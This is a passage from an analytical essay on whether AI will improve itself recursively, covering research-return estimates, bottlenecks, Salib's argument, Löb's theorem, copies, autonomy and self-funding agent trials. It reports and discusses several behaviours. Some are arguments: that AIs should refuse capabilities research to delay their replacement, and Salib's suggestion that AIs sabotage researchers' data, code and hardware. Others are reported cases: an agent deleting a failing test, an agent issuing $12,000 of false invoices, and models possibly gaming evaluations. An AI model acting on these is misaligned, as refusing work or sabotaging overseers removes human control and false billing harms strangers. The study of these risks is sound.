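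The r model allows for this, because ideas can get harder to find while r stays above 1. Over the decades that Bloom and colleagues studied, chip density doubled roughly twenty times while research effort doubled about four times, which implies an r of around 5. If every doubling of density had also doubled the research effort, chip progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. The figure for chips is no guide to AI software, but it shows that Thorstad's observation cannot settle the matter without a measurement of r.

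Economists measure r by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research input, over a period when both grew steadily. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate, 1.07. The computing needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, and r is the ratio of these growth rates on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), and Davidson and Houlden (2025). The last column below applies each central estimate to a first doubling of 12 months.

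| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 13.8 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 10.7 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 10.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 8.7 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 11.5 |

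Eth and Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above 1. The second doubling would take 28 months at the bottom of Tadepalli's range and 8 months at the top.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the rate of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a given result falls. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input triples every year. On that assumption, r would be about 0.8 if algorithmic progress is 2.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the largest models. It would be 1.6 at the rate of about sixfold a year estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), and 2.1 at tenfold, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list.

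*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives some reason to favour the higher figures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities and that outsiders have usually overestimated the compute used to train the company's models. Researchers generally infer algorithmic progress from the growth in capability that extra compute cannot explain, so if they overestimate compute, they will underestimate algorithmic progress. But research input may also have grown faster than the number of staff. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Correcting the compute estimates would raise r, while counting the extra research input would lower it. Nobody outside the companies can say which effect is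 larger.

### Bottlenecks in the research itself

Thorstad's other main objection is that a process with many parts may go no faster than its slowest part. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of training a model with two procedures that cost the same, only one of which AI can improve. Even if AI makes that procedure free, the total cost only halves, so rapid progress on it would eventually stop mattering.

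The r model treats research as a single quantity that any researcher can supply, so enough weak researchers equal one strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The revised model therefore requires AI both to become cheaper to run on tasks it can already do and to keep taking over tasks that only people could do before.

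How much the remaining human tasks hold things up depends on whether extra work elsewhere can make up for them. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited labour for them, research speeds up by a factor of at most

(1 ÷ (1−α))^(1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. At σ = 0, the tasks are like the ingredients of a fixed recipe, and automating half of them can at most double the pace. Automating nine-tenths can raise it tenfold. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the same shares allow a sixfold and a 370-fold increase. Someone who thinks bottlenecks will keep progress slow is therefore making a claim about σ, which economists have mostly estimated for other industries.

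Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain quantity from its plausible range, and progress accelerated in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. In 80 per cent of the simulations, the falling cost of running AI was a tighter limit than the spread of AI to new tasks.

That second result depends on the strong assumption that only the time a task takes a skilled person determines how hard it is for AI. Tadepalli treats AI as able to do every task up to a certain length, which METR calls a time horizon. In the model, each doubling of that horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work left to people. In the latest measurements, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, faster than Tadepalli assumed. But if some short tasks stay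 hard for AI for reasons other than their length, a longer horizon will not automate them, and the bottleneck could last longer than the model implies.

### Will experiments run out of chips?

Even an AI that did all the thinking would need chips to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. If every new idea needs a trial that uses a lot of compute, having more ideas mostly means that more of them wait to be tested.

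Eth and Davidson considered this objection and a related one, that training a new system from scratch takes months. They thought researchers could get around both. Better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for training runs and experiments in the past, so the same chips can run more of them each year. On this view, self-improvement produces some of the experimental capacity it needs.

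Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to test whether extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. They used the relative prices of labour and chips, since a company that can easily replace one with the other should buy more of whichever has become cheaper. In their baseline model, research labour and compute were strong substitutes, so extra researchers could make up for the shortage. In their alternative model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, there was almost no substitution, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips.

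The disagreement is over how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can test an idea on a small model and trust the result at full size, they can try more ideas as small tests come to need less compute. If they must test near the size of the largest models, and those models keep growing, the bigger tests use up the compute saved. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research compute, and the Cunningham analysis, which they co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

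OpenAI's figures are also inconclusive. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had grown as well.

Most estimates of r may be too high for a software-only loop, because researchers measured past progress while the supply of chips was growing rapidly. With a fixed supply, the same research might produce smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest, which suggests that some improvements help only with more training compute. This seems a stronger objection than the general observation that ideas get harder to find, though it matters less in practice because AI companies keep buying chips.

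### What AI was doing in AI research in 2026

The most direct measurement is how often agents finish real research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, compared with 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. We would expect a gap this large between kinds of work if some tasks remain bottlenecks.

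Longer tasks still needed more supervision. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

Anthropic's main account, *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Clark, appeared in June 2026. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it reports that the number of lines of code each engineer added per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. This is weak evidence of faster research, since agents can produce a lot of code that doesn't advance the work. A comparison of research decisions is more informative. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50 per cent of the time. Deciding what to try next is one of the tasks that sceptics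 expect people to keep doing longest.

Researchers' own estimates of their gains vary widely. Anthropic's staff estimated that their productivity had increased around fourfold. In a wider survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold increase in the value of their work. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because earlier METR research had shown people overestimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic also used a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was low. METR reviewed this argument, found that the survey supported the conclusion poorly, and criticised the argument for overlooking a substantial acceleration before research is fully automated.

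On 5 November 2026, the outside evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. AP (2026) reported the same day that an independent monitoring group said Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A doubling is large, though more staff and more chips could account for part of it. Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

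Cunningham and colleagues used the reported gains to estimate whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Past models gained one point for roughly every 15 per cent increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as though they were extra chips. This resembles another of Thorstad's observations, that exponential growth in inputs often produces only linear gains in performance. Progress could still accelerate, because each point on the index may make research much more productive. With an r of 1, each point has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself.

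The actual return was probably lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over that period, as Anthropic's staff believed, each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is too high, so the true return was probably lower still. They conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. But they also conclude that the return per point is increasing, so the average over 16 points is a poor guide to the return on the latest one.

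This is compatible with Tadepalli's result, because the 9 per cent figure applies to research in which people still do much of the work, while Tadepalli asks what happens if AI keeps taking over more of it. The loop could be too weak now and become strong enough later, even if r stays the same.

### Speed, surprise and motive

The threat model's improvement assumption requires only that machines produce more capable successors, which is much less than Good's explosion and could happen with r well below 1. Progress can also be fast without accelerating. Suppose that AI researchers start by doing ten times as much research as the human staff did (an invented figure) and that r is 0.7. The first doubling of software quality then takes 1.2 months instead of 12. Each later doubling takes longer, but the first eight take 34 months in total and multiply quality 256-fold. With r at 1.2 and no head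 start, eight doublings take 66 months. Debates about whether r exceeds 1 can distract from this initial jump, although a shortage of chips for experiments would reduce it.

Rapid progress makes every other assumption harder to assess. A safety test of one model provides less evidence about its successor if the successor is far more capable. Developers also have less time to fix any problems the test reveals.

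Acceleration could come as a surprise because its early stages can look much like those of a slowdown. After a first doubling of 12 months, an r of 1.07 predicts 11.5 months for the second, and an r of 0.83 predicts 13.8. Ordinary fluctuations could easily hide that difference. Most of the relevant research also happens inside companies, where it is harder for outsiders to observe. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the agents and how compute is allocated.

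OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan, who writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", supports shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based only on this loss could therefore miss some of the skills that matter most for automated research.

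Limits on a single model may also slow a company less than expected. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to such models fell by 59 per cent the following week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity.

None of this explains why a machine would try to grow. The equations apply equally well to AI systems that do research because a company directs them to and stop whenever someone asks. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He made docility a condition because his argument gave no grounds for predicting whether the machine would be docile.

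## Would a machine want to build a successor?

Good's argument requires the first ultraintelligent machine to design a better one. People might order it to, but in the threat model the machine does so for its own ends. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the usual reason for expecting this. A system can probably achieve whatever it wants better by becoming smarter, so AIs that can improve themselves probably will.

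But a successor may not share its builder's goals. Suppose the delivery company's agent trains a better planner, but the training happens to make it prioritize punctuality over fuel savings. The new planner is better at getting money and compute, but it uses them to improve punctuality, so the first agent would have saved more fuel by building nothing. Human developers also have the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its builder intended, which they call alignment.

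### Salib's argument

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that this problem should make self-improvement much less likely than most accounts of AI risk assume. He writes of what an AI would "fear", but only as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A more capable system with different goals is a danger to whatever built it.
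2. A machine cannot easily ensure that its successor shares its goals.
3. Machines will recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and they will be able to improve themselves before they can remove the danger.
4. Machines that would rather not improve can cooperate to prevent improvement.
5. Machines that could improve themselves will therefore mostly decline to, at least until they solve alignment.

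Salib takes his first premise from the standard case that advanced AI endangers people. He is addressing readers who accept that case, and he thinks it commits them to more than they have noticed. Someone who rejects that case has no reason to accept Salib's conclusion, but also has less reason to worry about self-improvement.

The second premise needs more defence because a machine seems to have an advantage over human developers. People cannot write down everything they value, but a machine could give its successor its own objective function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. Salib replies that systems often learn goals that differ from the formula. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained an AI to open locked chests and rewarded it only for opening them. Each chest used up a key, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers later gave the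 AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, because it had learned to pursue keys as well.

In Salib's example, an AI rewarded for making paper clips learns to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same formula, but the successor discovers that casting clips is quicker and learns to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but by the first machine's values it wastes metal. The first machine can't simply copy its learned goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret. The machine would face the same risk if it retrained itself instead of building a separate machine.

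Salib supports the third premise by comparing how hard the three abilities are. To recognise the danger, a system only has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have others. Most people can follow that reasoning, and GPT-4 could explain it. Few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. The abilities could arrive in another order, and a machine that could align its successors from the start would improve without pausing. But Salib thinks this would be likely only if alignment were easy, in which case people should solve it soon too.

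The fourth premise is about arms races. Human developers keep building stronger AI partly because they expect their rivals to. Salib thinks AIs might avoid such a race because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect each other's code. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

### How well the premises hold up

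Salib accepts that a machine could resume improving itself once it solved alignment, so it matters how long that would take. The discussion under *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an essay addressed partly to future AI systems, gives reasons to expect a short pause. If the problem is only just beyond human researchers, a slightly more capable machine might solve it. It could also run experiments on its own program and on the process that produced it. That process has already produced one system with the machine's goals, so a small variation on it might produce another.

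This is a serious problem for Salib's reassurance about easy alignment, which assumes that the task is about equally hard for people and machines. If a machine can pass on its goals more easily than people can install theirs, it could solve its own alignment problem while people had not solved theirs, which would make matters worse for people whose goals it did not share.

A machine might also avoid the problem by improving in small steps and checking each one. It could rent faster chips, write better tools or edit its harness without changing its weights. Salib answers that better hardware might require conspicuous projects such as a chip factory, and that even a large increase in speed could alter a system's priorities. The first point doesn't apply to rented chips, and the second is speculative. Accumulated error is a bigger difficulty. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of changing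 the goals unnoticed, a hundred independent steps have a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once. But five steps carry a risk of only about 5 per cent and might still improve the machine a lot.

Competition can make even a large risk worth taking. Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine sees a 30 per cent chance that a successor would keep its goals. It should not build the successor if it has an 80 per cent chance of achieving those goals itself, but it should if its developer is about to replace it and its chance of success without a successor is 5 per cent. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that impending replacement is a reason to refuse, since a model that helps with AI research is building the system that will displace it. This argument works only if refusing would delay the replacement. As one reader objected, an AI may reason that another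 company's AI will do the research anyway.

Another participant in the same discussion described a tabletop exercise in which the misaligned AIs, played by people, declined to improve themselves rapidly because they did not expect to control the result. In a different game, the American AI stopped contributing to capabilities research until people it trusted were in charge, though it remained willing to sabotage China's progress. These games show that people find Salib's reasoning natural when they play an AI, but they are poor evidence of what an AI would do.

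Some machines may have no reason to preserve their goals. An agent whose task is to make a piece of code run faster has succeeded when the code runs faster, even if a company then uses that code to train the agent's replacement. Salib's argument applies to systems with goals for the world long after the current task ends. Even some of those goals would favour successors of almost any kind. *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?*, where "foom" means very rapid self-improvement, includes a reply about AIs that want capability to keep growing. They would have to avoid wrecking the conditions for further growth, but they would not need their successors to share any particular goal about other things, such as paper clips.

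The most practical objection is that people may order the improvement. OpenAI's agents already do part of the company's research under human direction, and when a model refuses such work, its developer can retrain it or use another. Salib recognises that people might push AI past human level themselves, and suggests that AIs could respond by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. That might prevent a more capable system, but it would mean the existing systems had already escaped human control. The plateau he predicted has not appeared, since AI's time horizons were still growing rapidly in late 2026. But he predicted it only if AIs could influence whether the research went ahead, and so far they have mostly done the research that people asked for.

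Even if self-improvement is useful for almost any goal a machine might have, that is not enough to show that the machine will improve itself, because it may lose that goal in the process.

### The Löbian obstacle

A sufficiently careful machine might demand proof that its successor is safe. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013), studies this case through "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, an agent acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule.

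The builder cannot check the successor's future actions one at a time. If it could foresee them all, it would have little use for a more capable successor. It has to trust the successor's proofs in general. Let T be the formal theory (the axioms and rules of inference) in which both agents reason, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". For any statement φ that a particular action serves the goal, the builder needs

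□φ → φ

or in words, "if my successor proves that this action serves the goal, then it does". This looks harmless, but in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove it only when T already proves φ itself. One proof relies on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.
2. Add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory can now prove that T does not prove φ.
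3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. Since "φ is false" contradicts T, T proves φ.

The builder can therefore trust a proof that an action is safe only if it could have proved that without the successor. If it trusted every proof in T, including any proof of a falsehood such as 0 = 1, T would prove that falsehood too. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even without any improvement, because, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes, the machine cannot affirm that its reasoning before the modification is sound.

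A machine can still trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the result as a sequence of agents, each with a strictly weaker theory than the one before. For example, theory 0 could be ordinary arithmetic, with each later theory adding the axiom that everything provable in the previous theory is true. A machine using theory 100 can approve a successor using theory 99, which can approve one using theory 98, and so on, until the line reaches theory 0 after a hundred generations. Each successor can prove less than its predecessor, even though successors were supposed to become more capable.

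### What later work resolved

Researchers have found several ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Working through a small tiling result* has the builder prove that safety proofs will exist when they are needed, instead of proving safety directly, though the write-up describes this method as likely to be brittle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and constructs two logics that avoid the problem.

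Agents that reason with probabilities avoid this problem more simply. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that such agents would preserve themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems to that effect for agents that maximise expected utility, a numerical score for how good outcomes are. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

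In the most realistic of these theorems, the agent knows the rule it will use to make later choices, but not what it will choose. Such an agent has no strict preference for modifying itself. The proof makes the strong assumptions that each modification can change the response to only one situation, and that the agent can judge the value of its best future choice without knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Their agents also keep the same utility function throughout. The theorems cover deliberate changes to behaviour, whereas Salib is concerned that training changes the goals by accident.

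Trained neural networks do not choose actions by proving theorems, so the obstacle doesn't prevent them from building successors. Even a machine that did use proofs would need assumptions about the world, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that its proofs about its environment would therefore be no more reliable than statistical calculations. Self-editing agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on test results instead. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between such agents' scores on coding benchmarks and their potential for further improvement. Goals are probably harder to test than coding ability, so a machine that relied on such scores could easily approve a successor with different goals. The formal work still matters to anyone who wants certainty about a long line of successors, but we can learn little from it about how often an ordinary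 test would miss a change in goals.

There is little experimental evidence on how AI models treat their planned successors. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) lists "successor system manipulation" among seven categories of risky behaviour and reports tests of 11 open-weight models on more than 1,000 scenarios. Rates of risky behaviour ranged from 14 to 73 per cent, depending on the model. These rates combine all seven categories, including deception and cheating on tests, so they don't show how often a model tried to influence its successor. The researchers found large improvements between generations of models, but suspected that newer models might be recognising the tests and adapting to them.

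### Copies

An exact copy avoids the main risk of a successor. It has the same weights, so it starts with whatever goals the original had, and nobody has to interpret those goals to pass them on. Even so, it may not be an ally. Salib points out that a machine whose goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends creates a competitor when it copies itself, because each copy wants the metal for its own use. He expects such goals to be common, since training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. The likely effect of building another machine therefore depends on what the first one pursues:

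| What the machine pursues | Exact copy | More capable successor |
|---|---|---|
| A result, whoever achieves it | Helper | Helper if the goal survives, otherwise a stronger rival |
| Its own output | Equal rival | Stronger rival |
| Finishing the current task | Useful if it speeds up the task | Useful if it speeds up the task |
| Following instructions | Makes one when told to | Makes one when told to |

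Even copies that want the same result have to coordinate. Demski and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between a green and a red button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It earns $10 if it picks green both times, $5 if it picks red both times, and nothing otherwise. Green is the better choice only if the agent thinks its other choice has more than a one in three chance of being green. An agent that expects red will pick red, and can end up with only $5 even though both choices served the same goal. Choosing a complete plan in advance solves the problem, but copies that have run separately may have no such plan.

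Löb's theorem, which makes it hard to trust a successor, can help copies cooperate. Suppose two programs can each cooperate or defect, and each gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Each program reads the other's code, searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both searches would succeed and both programs would cooperate. The statement "both cooperate" therefore follows from its own provability, and Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of any such statement. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extended the theorem to programs with limited computing resources. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded version and derives that two copies of one program cooperate once the search limit is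 large enough.

Programs need not be identical to cooperate in this way, as Critch emphasises, but they must prove things about each other's code. Nobody can yet prove such things about the weights of a large language model. Copies of a model might still predict each other well because they respond alike, at least until different instructions and accumulated notes make them diverge.

The motive to copy and the motive to improve are separate assumptions. A machine could have good reason to make a thousand copies of itself and also to avoid training a successor. The copies would multiply, but their abilities would stay the same unless people or other machines improved them. Concern for its goals could even lead the machine to copy itself. If its developer plans to retrain or replace it, the successor might not share those goals, but a copy elsewhere would.

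## Three meanings of machine autonomy

A copy running outside its developer's control would have to keep working with nobody looking after it, and something would have to pay for the computer. Whether it would also have aims of its own is a separate question, but writers use the word "autonomous" for all three:

- **Operational autonomy:** the system works for long stretches without help.
- **Economic autonomy:** the system pays for its own running, or secures it in some other way.
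- **Motivational autonomy:** the system acts on aims that nobody gave it.

The autonomy that the threat model assumes is operational. Economic autonomy belongs under the assumption about supply, and motivational autonomy is only one way to meet the assumption about motive, since a person can also supply the aim. An aim here is a system's ultimate goal. If the means it chose also counted as aims, a satnav that chose a side road would have motivational autonomy.

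### Five test cases

| | Works without help | Secures its own running | Has aims nobody gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | For years, at a trivial job | No | No |
| Computer worm | Yes | Yes, on other people's computers | No |
| Company | Yes, though people do the work | Yes, from sales | Partly |
| Trading program with its own account | Yes | Yes, while it makes a profit | Only if training went wrong |
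| Coding agent working overnight | For hours, at a hard job | No | Only if training went wrong |

A thermostat can run unattended for longer than any AI agent has, so a measure of operational autonomy has to include the difficulty of the work as well as the time unattended.

The worm shows that a system can be out of control without having aims of its own. Its programmer may be unable to stop it, but it still runs only the code the programmer wrote.

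Companies are harder to classify. A company can outlive its founders and pursue profit in ways no single employee would have chosen, but people still set its aims and can change them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts corporations as human agents because human abilities constrain them and human values guide them.

Suppose the trading program pays for its server out of its profits. Its owner no longer has to fund it, but still chose profit as its aim. If the program misjudges a share price and loses money, Carlsmith would call the result unintended but not misaligned, because the program was pursuing the right objective badly. If training had instead taught it to make as many trades as possible, it would have an aim nobody intended, which is a mundane form of motivational autonomy. Salib's chest-opening AI, which learned to collect keys it didn't need,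 is a real example.

The coding agent works at a programmer's request on computers that the programmer's employer pays for. If it deletes a failing test to make the rest pass, observers may disagree about whether it misread the request or had learned to treat passing tests as a goal in itself. Distinguishing the three meanings of autonomy doesn't settle such cases, but it makes clear that the disagreement is about the agent's goals.

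### How an argument slides

The fact that AI agents already work autonomously for hours doesn't show that they will decide for themselves what to pursue. Their work is autonomous only in the operational sense, and only motivational autonomy involves deciding for oneself what to pursue.

It is easy to confuse the weaker meaning with the stronger one because "autonomy" has the stronger meaning when applied to people. Bengio and colleagues define human autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which includes setting goals that reflect one's own values. Elsewhere they write of AI agents' "autonomous operation", meaning only that the agents carry out long plans without help.

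*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moves from economic autonomy towards motivational autonomy when it states that an agent able to pay for itself "is no longer merely executing the user's intent". Self-funding only means that the agent can keep running after the user has lost interest. It may still be executing exactly the intent it started with, much as a standing order at a bank keeps paying for a gym that the customer no longer visits.

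Uuk and colleagues, summarising the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, similarly define delegated control as a system acting on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for commands. They say full delegation leads to a system that ignores human intentions and pursues goals "fully autonomously". But a system that stops waiting for commands does not necessarily start ignoring what people want.

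The three kinds of autonomy are connected. Long unsupervised operation gives a flaw in a system's aims more time to do damage, and self-funding removes one way of stopping the system, but neither causes the flaw.

### How long can agents work alone?

METR's time horizons are the most widely cited evidence on operational autonomy. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons that double about every 3.6 months grow roughly tenfold a year.

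In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". They wrote that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Part of this is now out of date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that the longest measured time horizon in January was about five hours, and that by March a forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year already looked much too low. The Toronto worm also ran for seven days, though on a simulated network.

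The 27-hour figure doesn't refute the February judgement outright, because a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, using the time a person needs for it, rather than how long an agent can work alone. Bengio and colleagues described it as how long an agent can work alone, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects this reading. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent working at five times human speed would finish a 27-hour task in under six hours. An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon, for example by solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems.

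An agent that succeeds half the time overall may also fail at some tasks every time. METR tested an agent built on GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of about that length. The agent always succeeded at roughly a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so running a failed task again often wouldn't help.

METR (2026) published further cautions from one of the method's main authors. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98 per cent, which the tests are too small to measure. The tasks are also self-contained, and none involves a series of exchanges with another person. An agent trying to run a business would constantly face such exchanges, as well as work that is not self-contained.

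METR's November update added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

Time-horizon estimates are also imprecise. Cotra gives a central estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not represent the same amount of progress each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

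Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. At an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios are for extrapolated horizons and don't show how far off METR's own measurements are. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks, which puts their 50 per cent horizon on that work at perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ. By late 2026, agents could do long pieces of software work alone when the goal was clear and somebody could check the result, but there was much less evidence that they could do messier work.

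### Agents that pay their own way

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue, E[R], at least covers its operating costs over some period:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Inference costs are the cost of running the model, and retry costs are the money spent on failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition may still depend on a single host, which can shut it down however much money it has.

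Developers have been trying to build such agents since at least 2025. Qu and colleagues cite one that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, but they don't give its costs, so it may not have broken even.

Two trials with real money went badly. In one, reported in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave an agent 24 hours to grow a business. The agent started with a working phone app with 61 users, a bank account holding $250, a $100 payment card, an email address, a computer with administrator access and unlimited use of the model. It made sound changes to the app's code but spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It gained five users and no new revenue.

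In the second trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They also earned nothing, and together they ran up about $2,800 in inference costs. Each agent would have had to earn about $133 per day just to keep its model running. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of its time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Another agent billed strangers over $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. The agents' owner had given them the aim of making money, so even the false invoices are not evidence of motivational autonomy.

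Few human founders would earn anything in three days, so these trials provide little evidence about slower businesses. Running Unattended, an AI-run business that publishes its finances, has 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue. A person opened its accounts and provided a prepaid card with $100. By the end of its second day, it had sold no copies of its product, a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. According to its log, another AI-run business selling similar kits still reported no revenue after about 200 days.

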